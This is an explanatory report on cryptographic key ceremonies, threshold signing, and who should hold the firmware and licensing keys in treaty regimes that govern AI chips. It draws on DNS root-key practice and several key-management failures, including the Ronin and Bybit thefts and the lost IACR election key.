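A ceremony needs several people in one building on the same day. IANA schedules each one at least 33 days before anyone needs the signatures, and keeps the following day free in case something goes wrong. If a safe's combination or an officer's metal key is lost, the procedure allows staff to force the lock in front of a witness and replace it.

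The pandemic was harder to plan for because it affected all the crypto officers at once. Having seven officers when only three are needed protects against individual illnesses and missed flights, but not against closed borders. IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies* shows that the April 2020 and February 2021 ceremonies each produced signatures for three quarters instead of one. *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels and Arends, 2026) reports that remote attendance also replaced travel and that normal ceremonies did not resume until 2022.

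Both changes kept the system running but reduced its protection. Staff had to guard signatures for longer before they were used. An officer watching by video has to trust the cameras and the people handling the cards on site.

A supplier caused the next delay. IANA generated a new root key signing key (KSK), KSK-2023, in April 2023, but had to abandon it because support for its HSMs was ending and the key would have outlasted them. IANA switched to another manufacturer's HSMs and generated KSK-2024 a year later.

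Replacing the root key is difficult because the computers that check signatures must have the new key before operators stop signing with the old one. Most of these computers are resolvers, which look up addresses for users. ICANN and Verisign postponed the first replacement from October 2017 to October 2018 because the signals from resolvers were confusing and some resolvers seemed not to have the new key.

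KSK-2024, the second replacement for the DNS root key, was published in January 2025, 21 months before the switch. A resolver that updates itself accepts a new root key only if the old key has signed it and the new key stays published for 30 days. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) points out that an attacker with a false key would therefore have to keep control for more than a month. By July 2026, more than 95% of the resolvers that report their keys had the new one, although many resolvers do not report.

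Ceremony 62 also produced signatures for use if the switch failed. Its four signing logs are labelled "forward", "extend" and, in two cases, "back-out". One set of signatures was for making the switch, another for postponing it, and the other two for undoing it or continuing at an earlier stage. The operators could therefore use any of these options without calling the crypto officers back. Under the procedure, they can reverse every stage until they revoke the old key.

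ICANN switched keys on 11 October and said four days later that it had completed the change on schedule, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry. ICANN had received reports of some affected systems and was still assessing them. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* mentions an administrator whose older mail servers could no longer look up signed domains, and a router whose firmware knew only the old key. ICANN plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027.

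### What the witnesses cannot see

A ceremony makes it hard for a few dishonest people to use the key secretly. PTI assumes that 5% of the people in trusted roles are dishonest, and says the chance that they include a group able to misuse the key is less than one in a million. A rough calculation agrees. An activation needs an administrator, an internal witness and the two safe controllers, and each site has at least two people for each of these jobs. With two people, the chance that at least one is dishonest is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. The chance that at least three of the seven crypto officers are dishonest is about 0.38%. Multiplying these together gives

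0.0975⁴ × 0.0038 ≈ 0.0000003

or about one in three million.

This assumes that each person's honesty is independent of the others'. If one order could direct the administrator, the witness and both controllers, only the officers could stop them, and the chance would rise to 0.38%, or about one in 270.

Even that may overstate the protection, because a ceremony is better at leaving evidence of misuse by the staff as a whole than at preventing it. The officers take home metal keys, but their smart cards stay in the building with the HSM. Staff who can force a lock when an officer loses a key could also force three locks without telling the officers. Outsiders might well find out afterwards, though, because the staff would have to deal with the cameras, entry logs, numbered bags and broken locks.

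Witnesses also can't see inside the HSM. When it generates a key, the administrator reads out the fingerprint, a hash that identifies the key, and everyone writes it down. A dishonest manufacturer could have built the HSM to choose keys that the manufacturer can work out. The fingerprint, the logs and the film would still look normal, as Crypto AG's machines did to most of its customers. When a new HSM arrives, IANA compares the serial numbers of the device and its bag with information the manufacturer sends separately. This helps catch someone who swaps the device in transit, but it relies on the manufacturer's honesty.

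Witnesses also can't tell whether the signed content is harmless. The checks on Verisign's request show that the keys belong to Verisign, but not that Verisign is guarding the matching private keys or will sign only correct lists. If a chip vendor signed firmware at a ceremony, witnesses could confirm that the file was the one the reviewers had approved, but they would still depend on those reviewers to have found any backdoor.

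A ceremony held after a key was created cannot show whether someone copied the key earlier. KSK-2024 is less exposed to this problem because it was created in a ceremony, and IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 53 Day 2* (2024) includes the generation log and footage. Witnesses could follow the copies listed in the script but could not rule out another copy made by a hidden function of the HSM.

IANA (2026) reported a sixteenth consecutive audit of the root key system without exceptions. That is good evidence that staff follow the rules. It is much weaker evidence about the HSM, and it does not remove the participants' dependence on several groups of people:

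- The authors of the script decide what everyone else looks at. If something unexpected happens, the administrator alone decides what to do, after consulting the internal witness. A committee of ICANN and PTI representatives can also change the practice statement, with immediate effect if it thinks security requires this.
- The HSM's manufacturer can build in a weakness or, as in 2023, stop supporting the product. Outsiders can examine the laptop's published software, but they cannot inspect the HSM in the same way.
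- The facility's staff control the doors, cameras and safes between ceremonies.
- The host government could give orders to ICANN, PTI and Verisign or seize the equipment, since both sites and all three organisations are in the United States.

### Creating a root key for AI chips

An attestation root for AI chips would need a ceremony when it is created, because rivals who were absent could never rule out that someone had already copied it. NVIDIA's existing root has this problem. A Chinese official who watched the company use it still would not know who else has it, so the parties would need a new root.

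Most of the root-zone steps would carry over, including the separate safes, the numbered bags, the offline laptop and the recording. The table lists the steps that would have to change if rival states were the witnesses.

| Step | Root zone | AI-chip root |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the script | IANA's staff write it | Both sides write it and test it on spare equipment |
| Obtaining the HSM | IANA buys it and checks serial numbers | Both sides draw it at random from a larger batch and take other units apart |
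| Generating the key | One HSM does it alone | Both sides contribute to the key |
| Approving use | Any three of seven crypto officers | The approvers must include people from both sides |
| Handling surprises | The administrator decides | Work stops until both sides agree |
| Checking the request | Verisign confirms its own keys | Both sides confirm which factory will use the certificate and for how many chips |
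| Guarding the equipment | IANA's staff | Guards from both sides, with separate cameras and locks |

The two sides would probably argue most about the HSM. They could start from an open design, such as the CrypTech HSM mentioned in NLnet Labs' *Supporting DNSSEC Key Signing Ceremonies*. Each side could also bring random data from its own generator for the HSM to mix into the new key. A manufacturer that could predict the HSM's own random numbers could not then work out the key. But a rigged HSM could ignore the added data, and no witness could check whether it had without seeing the private key.

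A simpler arrangement is for each side to create its own root on equipment it trusts. Every chip would carry a certificate under each root, and the verifier would reject any chip missing one. A disloyal custodian on one side could not certify a false chip alone, but either side could block new chips by refusing to sign, as with shared approval of firmware. Threshold signing, in which several devices produce one signature without ever assembling the whole key, also avoids trusting a single HSM.

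A ceremony modelled on ICANN's for the root zone would leave a larger gap further down the chain. ICANN's key signs a short list of keys for one well-known company, whereas an AI-chip root key would sign certificates for factories. However carefully the two governments guarded the root key, a provisioning engineer at a factory could still certify false chips with no foreign witness present.

The regime would therefore also need controls at the factory. If the root certificate covers a batch of 100,000 chips, the factory's HSM could be set to stop after 100,000 signatures, and inspectors could compare its log with the number of chips that leave the building. Defective chips would complicate the count, so inspectors would also have to confirm that those chips' certificates had been revoked. The vendor might keep these production records from the public, but both governments would need to see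 them.

After inspectors confirmed that a chip already in use was genuine, the new root could certify its existing public key. But no rival was watching when NVIDIA gave its H100 chips their identity keys. If anyone kept copies of the private keys, they could impersonate those chips, and the new certificates would make the impersonation more convincing.

Introducing the new root should be easier than it was for DNS. A treaty would have a few verifiers, which the parties could test one by one, while ICANN had to rely on partial signals from resolvers worldwide. The parties could copy the 30-day wait to give each side time to object to a root it did not recognise. They could also prepare signatures for a return to the old root. They should leave these out of an emergency change, because if the old key had been stolen, using them would make the thief's copy valid again.

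The parties would also have to plan for a witness who does not arrive. In DNS the likely causes are illness and travel, but a rival government could refuse a visa or keep its own representative at home. Signing certificates for nine months of production in advance, as IANA did with its DNS signatures in 2020, would keep honest factories running during a dispute. But a government that later found evidence against a factory would already have approved its chips for the full nine months.

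## How does threshold signing work, and when do its signers fail together?

In a key ceremony, everyone depends on the one hardware security module (HSM) that holds the whole private key. Threshold signing divides the key among n holders, any k of whom can sign together without assembling the whole key. This protects a verification regime against a few disloyal or absent holders, but much less so if several of them depend on the same company, program or government.

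### Splitting a secret

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the basic method in 1979. Suppose the secret is 7 and the slope, chosen at random, is 6. The line y = 7 + 6x then crosses the vertical axis at the secret. Each of three holders gets the line's height at a different value of x as a share: 13 at x = 1, 19 at x = 2 and 25 at x = 3.

Any two holders can recover the secret. Between the shares 13 and 25, the line rises by 12 over two steps, or 6 per step, so the secret, one step back from 13, is 7. One holder alone learns nothing, because a line through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. A scheme that requires three holders uses a curve with a squared term, which three points determine. In general, k-of-n sharing uses a polynomial of degree k − 1. Real systems work with remainders after division by a huge prime number, so a share doesn't reveal even the rough size of the secret.

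Shares work well for protecting rarely used keys, such as the backups of the DNS root key, but poorly for a key in regular use, because the holders must combine their shares on one computer before they can sign. Whoever controls that computer, or wrote its software, can copy the key and then sign without the holders. The person who chose the secret and calculated the shares also knew the whole key from the start.

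### Creating a key that nobody has seen

Distributed key generation removes the need for one person to deal out the shares. Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira, in *REACTIVE*, describe how election trustees use it to create the key that will decrypt the votes. Every holder invents a line and sends each of the others one value from it. The holders then add up what they have:

| | For holder 1 | For holder 2 | For holder 3 |
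|---|---|---|---|
| Holder 1's line, 2 + x | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Holder 2's line, 4 + 2x | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Holder 3's line, 1 + 3x | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| Share | 13 | 19 | 25 |

These are the same shares as before, so the secret is again 7, the sum of 2, 4 and 1. But this time nobody has calculated it, and each holder knows only one of the three numbers.

Each holder also publishes a disguised version of the numbers in their line, using a calculation that is easy to do but practically impossible to reverse. The other holders use it to check that the values they received are consistent. Combining the disguised versions of 2, 4 and 1 gives the group's public key.

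A holder who publishes last may be able to cheat. Benaloh and colleagues give an example with three holders, all of whom must take part, where two are dishonest. One of the dishonest holders waits for the others' disguised numbers, chooses a private key, and publishes whatever number makes the total match that key. The same holder can fake the values that the honest holder will check, so the honest holder notices nothing. One person now knows a key that should have required three. A published security proof did not account for this attack. Holders can prevent it by committing to their numbers before anyone reveals them, or by proving that they know the secrets behind them. In an AI agreement, the two dishonest holders could be allied governments.

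### The two rounds of FROST

*The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) describes how holders of such shares can sign. It is a public specification from an internet research group, not a standard. A coordinator selects at least k holders, carries messages between them and assembles the signature, but never has the key.

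In the first round, each selected holder picks two secret random numbers, known as nonces, and sends the coordinator a disguised version of both. In the second round, the coordinator sends these holders the message to sign and the full list of disguised nonces. Each holder uses the message, the list and the public key to calculate a number called the challenge, then combines the challenge with its nonces and key share to make a signature share. The coordinator adds up the signature shares.

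A simplified example with one nonce per holder shows why the key never has to appear. Someone with the whole key would calculate nonce + secret × challenge. Holders 1 and 2 could recover the secret as 2 × 13 − 19 = 7, so holder 1 multiplies its share by 2 and holder 2 multiplies its share by −1. If their nonces are 4 and 6 and the challenge is 5, they send:

Holder 1: 4 + 2 × 13 × 5 = 134

Holder 2: 6 − 19 × 5 = −89

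The sum is 45. Someone with the whole key and a nonce of 10 would get the same result, because 10 + 7 × 5 = 45.

The nonce hides the holder's share and must never be used twice. If holder 1 reused the nonce 4 with a challenge of 7, it would send 186. Subtracting the earlier 134 cancels the nonce and leaves 52, from which anyone who knows the two challenges can work out the share, 13. A loyal holder could make this mistake by restoring a device from an old backup. FROST's extra nonce ties each signature share to one message and one list of signers, which stops a dishonest participant from combining pieces from several sessions into a forgery.

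A finished FROST signature looks like an ordinary one, so a device that checks Ed25519 signatures, a common type, can check it without a code change. For devices that expect RSA or ECDSA signatures, the signers would need a threshold method made for those types.

Every holder that the coordinator selects has to finish the procedure. If one sends a false signature share, the attempt fails, but the coordinator can identify that holder and try again with another. The specification provides no way to identify a holder who doesn't answer, so the application has to detect that itself.

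The coordinator also chooses the message. Connolly and colleagues let each application decide how holders check what they sign. Careless holders could therefore sign whatever the coordinator sends, no matter how many of them there are.

### One signature or several

A regime could also require k ordinary signatures, each from a separate key. Caliptra, for example, requires signatures from both the vendor and the owner.

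| | Threshold signature | List of separate signatures |
|---|---|---|
| What the chip needs | The same check as for a single signer | Several public keys, and logic to count valid signatures |
| Who signed | Hidden | Visible |
| Working together | Holders exchange messages for each signature | Each holder can sign alone, at any time |
| Replacing a holder | New shares, same public key | The chip must accept a new public key |
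| Signature method | The same for everyone | Can differ between holders |

A threshold signature could suit chips already in use, whose checking logic may be impossible to change, but only if those chips can accept a new key. The parties would need one, as they would for the attestation root, and older chips may have no way to accept it.

A threshold signature doesn't show which holders signed, which is a disadvantage when investigators want to know who approved a bad release. The coordinator can check each signature share against that holder's public key, so it could identify the signers if it kept records and the holders' devices used authenticated connections. With a list of separate signatures, anyone who has the signed file can see which keys approved it.

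Threshold schemes make staff changes easier because the holders can refresh their shares. They jointly create a random line that passes through zero, such as y = 2x, and add its values to their shares. The shares 13, 19 and 25 become 15, 23 and 31, but the secret is still 7. A thief who stole 13 last year and 23 this year would calculate 2 × 13 − 23 = 3 instead of 7. Refreshing does not help if two holders keep their old shares, because 13 and 19 still give 7. Former staff would therefore have to destroy their shares in a way that others could verify.

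### Post-quantum signatures and NIST's programme

A large quantum computer could calculate a Schnorr, ECDSA or RSA private key from the public key. Dividing the key among several holders would not protect it, because the attacker would not need to corrupt any of them. Post-quantum signatures should resist such attacks, but the work of signing is harder to divide. A Schnorr signature is essentially a sum, so each holder can calculate part of it. In ML-DSA, a post-quantum standard, the signer must discard attempts that would leak information about the key. Several holders would have to do this together without revealing the discarded attempts to one another.

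The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited teams in January to submit threshold versions of both older and post-quantum methods (Brandão and Peralta, 2026, *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*). Teams must first present a preview, then submit a full package with a specification, open-source code, test results and a statement about patents.

By 20 November, NIST had listed 60 previews from three rounds, although some concern encryption or supporting tools. Three propose threshold ML-DSA, one covers FALCON, which NIST is also standardising, and at least two cover hash-based signatures. NIST had not set a deadline for the full packages. The publications it lists for the project are reports, a bulletin, a draft and the call; none is a standard.

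Another preview proposes a threshold version of HAWK, a post-quantum signature that NIST was reviewing. In July, Anthropic reported an attack on HAWK that it had found using its Claude Mythos Preview model, and HAWK's designers later withdrew the scheme, according to The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026). A serious flaw in a scheme's mathematics can defeat all the holders at once, even if they are honest and work in different countries. With a list of separate signatures, each party could use a different method, and an attacker would have to break several. A list therefore looks like the safer choice for a regime that needs post-quantum approval in the next few years, if the chips can be built to check it.

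### The trade between forgery and loss

Raising k makes forgery harder but also makes it more likely that the holders cannot sign. The table assumes a 5% chance that each holder is corrupt and a separate 5% chance that each is unavailable, for example because of a lost share. The last column adds a 1% chance that a single cause, such as an order from a common superior, corrupts every holder.

| Rule | Forgery possible | Signing blocked | Forgery possible, with common cause |
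|---|---|---|---|
| One holder | 5% | 5% | 6% |
| 3-of-3 | 0.0125% | 14.3% | 1.0% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 0.12% | 1.1% |
| 4-of-7 | 0.02% | 0.02% | 1.0% |

Without a common cause, going from 3-of-5 to 4-of-7 makes forgery six times less likely. With one, it hardly changes the result.

The middle column doesn't include cases where corrupt holders refuse to sign. If they refuse whenever it benefits them, they block a 3-of-5 scheme 0.8% of the time and a 3-of-3 scheme more than a quarter of the time.

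For its 2025 election, the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) used Helios, an online voting system, and chose the strictest rule, which required all three trustees' private keys to decrypt the result. After voting closed in November, one trustee, Moti Yung, could not find his key, so the IACR could not count the votes (IACR, 2025). In its announcement, which Gutmann (2025) reproduces in *When your security is too secure*, the IACR called the loss "an honest but unfortunate human mistake".

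heise online's *WTF* reported that the association reran the election under a 2-of-3 rule, with a written procedure for looking after the keys, and that Yung resigned as trustee. A reader commenting on Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025) asked whether two trustees could now collude, and they could. Under the table's assumptions, the new rule makes collusion 58 times more likely but reduces the chance of a lost election from one in seven to one in 138.

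The failure was avoidable without new mathematics. Helios had no built-in 2-of-3 option, according to the podcast episode *The IACR Can't Decrypt with Matt Bernhard* (Security Cryptography Whatever, 2025), but Benaloh and colleagues describe a simple way to get one. Three trustees sit around a table, and each gives a copy of their key to the person on their left. Any two of them then have all three keys.

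The IACR could repeat its election, but a vendor that lost the only firmware key its chips accept could never update those chips again.

Keys can also be lost through a common cause. In March 2026 the Swiss canton of Basel-Stadt could not open its electronic ballot box, which held more than 2,000 votes from citizens living abroad. The canton's chancellery had created two keys and saved each on three USB sticks, according to Swissinfo's *Que pensent les spécialistes du mystère de l'urne de vote électronique verrouillée*. Reading the sticks also required a code, which evidently worked before the vote and failed afterwards. Prosecutors were still looking for the cause, and the experts Swissinfo interviewed thought an outside attack unlikely. Keeping three copies protects against losing a stick, but not against the failure of a code that all three need.

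### Three thefts and a faulty script

Cryptocurrency companies have protected large sums with threshold keys and lists of signatures for years. Three of their failures show how key holders can lose their independence.

Ronin is a network that moved money for an online game. Withdrawals needed signatures from five of its nine validators. Sky Mavis, the company behind the game, ran four of them. In November 2021 the organisation that ran a fifth temporarily allowed Sky Mavis to sign for it, to cope with heavy traffic. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission. In March 2022 attackers broke into Sky Mavis, used all five signatures and took about $600 million. Nobody noticed for six days. If each of nine independent validators had a 5% chance of being corrupt, five or more would be corrupt about once in 30,000 cases. That calculation didn't apply to Ronin, because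 breaking into one company was enough to get five signatures.

Multichain, a service that moved assets between cryptocurrency networks, split its keys into shares held by computers on its own network. In July 2023 more than $100 million left its accounts without explanation. The company's remaining staff then said that Chinese police had detained the chief executive in May, and that all the computers holding shares had run under his personal cloud account. No court or independent investigator has publicly confirmed the whole story. If it is right, his detention left nobody able to maintain the system, and anyone who got into his cloud account could have moved the money. Customers couldn't have seen this from the signatures, because a threshold signature looks the same whether one person or ten people control the shares.

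The key holders at the exchange Bybit were separate people, each with their own key. In February 2025 several of them approved what looked like a routine transfer between the company's own wallets. Attackers had broken into the computer of a developer at Safe, whose website Bybit used to prepare transfers, and altered the site's code. The signers saw the expected transfer on the screen while their devices signed a different one. The devices could display some of the real data, but in a form that was hard to interpret. Bybit lost about $1.5 billion, and the FBI attributed the theft to North Korea.

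A 2026 case at eMudhra, an Indian company that issued website certificates, involved an honest error. Financial Express' *From a Python bug to global security scare* reports that staff created 16 key pairs correctly at a ceremony in April 2025. Engineers then wrote a script to move the keys to sites in the United States and Europe. A bug in the script cut most of the digits off eight private keys, reducing one 116-digit key to the number 4. An outside researcher worked out the keys, browser makers blocked the certificates, and eMudhra left the international certificate business.

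The same script could ruin a threshold scheme, although the eight keys did not form one. If five holders in five countries used it to move their shares to new devices, all five shares could become easy to guess. The ceremony would not prevent this, because the shares would be weakened afterwards.

### Conditions for independent holders

A regime can test its holders' independence by looking for anything that would let one person or one mistake affect k of them.

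| What to keep separate | The arrangement fails if |
|---|---|
| Employers | One manager can instruct or dismiss k holders |
| Jurisdictions | One government can compel or detain k holders |
| Devices | One administrator can log in to k devices, or open the safe where they are stored |
| Software | One team's update reaches k devices |
| Information | k holders learn what they are signing from the same screen or the same person |

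Elections show that people rarely meet all five. Benaloh and colleagues examined several deployments and found that trustees mostly press the buttons they are told to press, on equipment that someone else provides. In Franklin County, Idaho, ordinary citizens served as trustees in 2022, using devices with software already installed. Each device needed its trustee's fingerprint, but the election administrator kept the devices in safes afterwards, along with copies of the keys on USB drives. The administrator therefore had physical access to all the devices and keys, despite the threshold.

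The Swiss postal service holds four election keys on machines with four different operating systems, so that a flaw in one system won't expose all four keys. But three of the systems are versions of Linux, so a backdoor in a shared library, like the one in XZ Utils, might affect all three. The teams that run the machines also seem to answer to the same management. The cantons generate further keys themselves, which may add more independence than a fifth operating system would.

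Benaloh and colleagues would ideally have trustees bring their own devices and independently written software, but know of no current deployment that does this. It would be expensive. The code for distributed key generation is long enough that even an expert may not want to review it during a ceremony, and programs from different teams must work together without error. The FROST specification makes compatibility easier by including test data that each team can use to check its program. Independent teams will probably make more mistakes in total than a single team, but each mistake should affect fewer holders.

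Giving signers separate information may be the easiest condition to meet, because each holder of a firmware key could check files against a reproducible build made in its own country. At Bybit, an independent check of the transaction on a second system could have exposed the substitution.

Benaloh and colleagues warn that election organisers may be tempted to keep copies of every trustee's key, because the public tends to blame them when a trustee loses one. The embarrassment at the IACR can only have strengthened that temptation. An AI verification agency might secretly keep spare shares for the same well-meant reason, and one employee with access to them could then sign alone. Openly agreeing on a k that allows for some lost shares reduces the temptation.

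The smallest number of people who could produce k signature shares should therefore count for more than the nominal threshold. At Ronin, getting five signatures required the cooperation of only one company. Even one shared employer makes a large difference. Suppose two of the holders in a 3-of-5 scheme always do what the same manager says, and the manager and the other three holders each have a 5% chance of being corrupt. Forgery is then possible 0.7% of the time, the same as in a 2-of-3 scheme with independent holders.

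## Who should hold the keys when the parties distrust each other?

If three of seven key custodians answer to one government and three to another, the seven may make only three independent decisions, because each government can order its own custodians to sign or refuse, however honest they are. Rival states therefore have to agree on how many signatures each kind of decision needs and which governments they must come from.

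The most developed answer is part of the FlexHEG proposal in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025). A small open-source computer, called the guarantee processor, would share a tamper-proof enclosure with an AI chip. Everything entering or leaving the chip would pass through this processor, so it could sign claims about the chip's work. For example, it could certify that training a model took less than an agreed amount of computing without revealing the exact figure. If someone broke into the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and perhaps destroy the chip too. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues acknowledge that early versions may have to compromise on security.

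The guarantee processor could also enforce rules, such as halting any training run above a certain size unless the model had passed agreed safety tests. The chip's owner could not remove such a rule, because the device would accept new firmware only if enough approvers had signed it. The approvers, probably major states or groups of states, would therefore decide what the world's AI chips may do.

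### How the device counts signatures

Petrie and Aarne give the check as a short program. The device holds a list of the approvers' public keys and the number k of approvals it needs. When someone submits new firmware with a set of signatures, the device does the following:

1. It computes the hash of the firmware.
2. It takes the first signature and ignores it if the signer is not on the list.
3. It also ignores the signature if it has already counted that signer.
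4. Otherwise it uses the signer's public key to check the signature against the hash.
5. If the signature is valid, it adds the signer to the count, and accepts the firmware as soon as the count reaches k.
6. If not, it moves on to the next signature. If the signatures run out before the count reaches k, it rejects the firmware.

The third step prevents one approver from submitting the same approval several times, but one government could still control several entries on the list, because the device checks keys and has no information about who employs their holders. The signatures cover only the firmware file, so anything else the approvers want to agree on, such as an expiry date, has to be inside that file.

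### Updates that expire

*Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) applies this check to a treaty. In its basic design, every approver must sign each new version of the rules. Each version expires after a period written into it, for example three months, and any device without a newer version then locks down. If the approvers cannot agree on a replacement, a majority can extend the current version.

Expiry forces owners to install new rules they would rather avoid. The first versions might last only a month, because new firmware usually has bugs that need quick fixes. Later versions could last longer.

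Without the extension rule, any approver could refuse to sign and wait for everyone's chips to stop. This would be most dangerous if the approver were a state that had secretly learned to bypass the device on its own chips, because that state could keep computing while its rivals' data centres shut down, or demand concessions in exchange for its signature.

### Unanimity or a supermajority

Requiring unanimous approval lets each state block rules aimed at it. Under a supermajority, the other states could slow down a type of chip that only one country uses, or threaten to do so until that country shared its technology. Requiring all future rules to be neutral would solve this, but Aarne and Petrie doubt that anyone can define neutrality precisely enough for a chip to check. They expect each major state to demand enough votes to block changes by itself, which would give each of them a veto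 again.

The disadvantage of unanimity is that rules change slowly. The approver most tolerant of risk limits how strict the rules can become, and a larger group is more likely to include a very tolerant one. Suppose each approver independently supports a proposed rule 90% of the time. Three approvers would all support it 73% of the time, and seven would all support it only 48% of the time. If the rule needed only five of the seven, it would pass 97% of the time. Governments' decisions are not independent, so these figures only illustrate how quickly the chance of unanimity can fall as approvers are added. Smaller states could act together as one approver, which would include them without giving each a veto.

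Unanimity also makes a bad rule hard to repeal, because any party can block the update that would remove it. The states that write the first version therefore have a lasting advantage.

If the approvers cannot agree on new rules, a majority can keep the old ones in force, but someone has to decide whether it should. Aarne and Petrie consider letting a deadlock stop AI research, on the grounds that all major states should consent to work that endangers them. Chips that serve finished models could keep running under a permanent baseline ruleset that no approver can withdraw. This ruleset might allow any computation on a small enough cluster. However, if it turned out to have a loophole, approvers could not force owners to accept a repair.

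If k of n votes are enough to approve an update, a state that wants a veto needs n − k + 1 votes. Aarne and Petrie write n − k, which is one too few. Under a 5-of-7 rule, two refusals still leave five signatures, so the update passes. *Strong Federations* (Dilley, Poelstra and colleagues, 2016) gives the correct number for a cryptocurrency network that approves its records in a similar way.

Aarne and Petrie think states would have good reason to make their representatives vote together, even if votes in principle belonged to individuals who were free to disagree with their government. So the number of governments with a veto matters more than the number of people with keys.

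### Two valid versions at once

Allowing approvers to extend an expiring version creates an opportunity to cheat. Suppose five approvers all sign a stricter version 8, but some of them then secretly extend version 7 and keep using it in a few of their data centres. The devices there have a valid extension and cannot detect that version 8 exists.

Because everyone had to sign version 8, everyone who signs the extension has approved two conflicting versions. If an extension needs only one signature, one dishonest approver can grant it alone. If it needs a majority of the five, three approvers must cheat together. A higher threshold makes secret extensions harder but honest ones easier to block. With only three approvers, a majority is two, so any two can refuse to extend the current version and pressure the third.

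Dilley and colleagues give a more general formula, in which at least 2k − n people must sign both versions if each version needs k of n signatures. Under 5-of-7, for example, the two versions need ten signatures from seven people, so at least three people must sign both.

Two versions could also overlap even if everyone is honest. If a majority extends version 7 by three months during a dispute and everyone agrees on version 8 a week later, an owner could stay on version 7 until the extension ends. Shorter extensions would reduce the overlap but require more frequent votes.

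Attestation with rollback protection is only a partial remedy, because a state could claim that chips in a hidden data centre were lost in transit. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest keeping each approver's private key inside its own guarantee processor. This device would put a serial number or time on everything it signs, keep a record, and block approval of two versions for the same period. They leave the details to further research.

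### Thresholds for different acts

Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring a supermajority to approve replacing the whole system and a smaller majority to approve changing a setting within a fixed range. For offline licensing, Petrie and colleagues mention operating licences that need a signature from any one of a group of governments, from a majority, or from all of them.

A chip stops without a licence, so the number of states that must sign each licence determines who can shut chips down. If any one of five states can issue a licence, a chip stops only when all five refuse, but if all five must sign, any one of them can stop every chip by refusing.

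| Act | Suitable threshold | Protection | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a restriction | All major states | No state faces a rule that it rejected | One refusal or lost key blocks the change |
| Changing a setting within an agreed range | A majority | Faster decisions | A bloc with a majority chooses the setting |
| Extending the current rules | A majority | One state cannot let everyone's chips stop | A dishonest majority can secretly keep old rules in use |
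| Letting a chip keep operating | Any one major state | No single state can shut down another's chips | One stolen key can license any chip |

A licence that any major state can issue is therefore useful mainly against smaller actors, such as a group that has stolen chips. It cannot restrain a major state, which would license its own data centres. It also gives thieves more places to steal a useful key. If each of five states has an independent 1% chance of losing control of its licence key, the chance that at least one does is 4.9%.

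### Keys that can stop a chip

A compromised key does less damage in a regime that only verifies, where devices report what the chips did and states punish violations by other means. Someone with enough update keys could install firmware that signs false reports, which might hide a violation until another layer of verification exposed it. But if a custodian lost a key or refused to sign, the chips would keep working with their existing firmware.

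In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes building thousands of tiny security circuits into each chip. Each circuit would control a function that the chip needs and disable it unless a fresh licence arrived. Ten thousand of them would take up about 0.5% of a chip like NVIDIA's H100. An attacker would have to defeat most of the circuits without damaging the functions they control, so the design should be very hard to bypass physically.

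The custodians would then be an easier target than the chip. Someone who stole the licensing keys could approve any number of chips without tampering with them, and destroying every copy of the keys would permanently disable the chips, because the matching public keys are built into the circuits and no update can change them. Petrie recommends requiring several independent parties to use the keys together, storing the keys in hardware security modules, and keeping backups in different places. Using separate keys for different batches of chips would limit a theft to one batch, but only if different people held them.

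Baker and colleagues advise caution about any verification tool that can also be used for enforcement, and suggest requiring several parties to approve each enforcement action. This would protect a country from one hostile custodian, but not from an alliance that held enough keys to approve an action by itself.

Aarne and Petrie use a simple game to compare the two kinds of agreement. Two rivals each value a stable agreement at 1 and victory in an AI race at W. If the agreement breaks down, the race ends in catastrophe for both with probability c. Otherwise the side that cheated first wins with probability q. Losing is worth nothing, so cheating pays if

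W × (1 − c) × q > 1

With W = 1.5 and c = 10%, cheating is worthwhile only if q is above 74%. If an agreement only verifies compliance, a rival that detects the cheating can immediately start racing too, which keeps q fairly close to 50%. Under enforced rules, the old restrictions would still apply to the rival's chips, and the cheater could refuse to sign an update that lifted them. If this delay raised q from 60% to 80%, the expected value of cheating would rise from 0.81 to 1.08, making it worthwhile.

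The values are guesses, and the result depends heavily on them. If states valued victory twice as much as the agreement, they would do better by cheating whenever q was above 56%. Enforced rules can also stop a government from abandoning the agreement overnight, an advantage the formula leaves out. Aarne and Petrie still judge that a verification-only agreement would probably be more stable, provided it dealt with the risks that led to it. Their argument gives the parties a reason to avoid creating keys that can stop chips unless verification proves inadequate.

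### Three custodians from each bloc and one neutral

Suppose two blocs appoint three custodians each and accept a seventh from a neutral country. The table compares four approval rules. The middle column assumes that bloc A's custodians follow its orders and that bloc A has a 5% chance of having recruited each of the other four custodians. The last column assumes that both blocs want the update but each key has a 5% chance of being unavailable. All these chances are independent.

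| Rule | Bloc A can pass an update that bloc B rejects | Missing keys block an update that both blocs want |
|---|---|---|
| Any 4 of 7 | 18.5% | 0.02% |
| Any 5 of 7 | 1.4% | 0.4% |
| Two of three from each bloc | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| All 7 | 0.0006% | 30% |

At 4-of-7, the neutral custodian is a single point of failure because they can give either bloc the fourth signature it needs. Bloc A could also recruit one of bloc B's custodians, but that person would have to betray a government, while the neutral might side with bloc A out of honest conviction, under pressure from home or because of a misunderstanding. The neutral could even sign one version with bloc A and a conflicting one with bloc B, since two groups of four drawn from seven custodians can have as few as one member in common (2 × 4 − 7 = 1).

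If five of the seven custodians must sign, neither bloc can approve an update without a signature from the other. Either bloc can block an update on its own, but only if all three of its custodians refuse. The neutral still has some influence, because a bloc with the neutral's support needs only one signature from the other side instead of two. If each bloc has lost a key, only five keys remain, so no update can pass without the neutral's signature.

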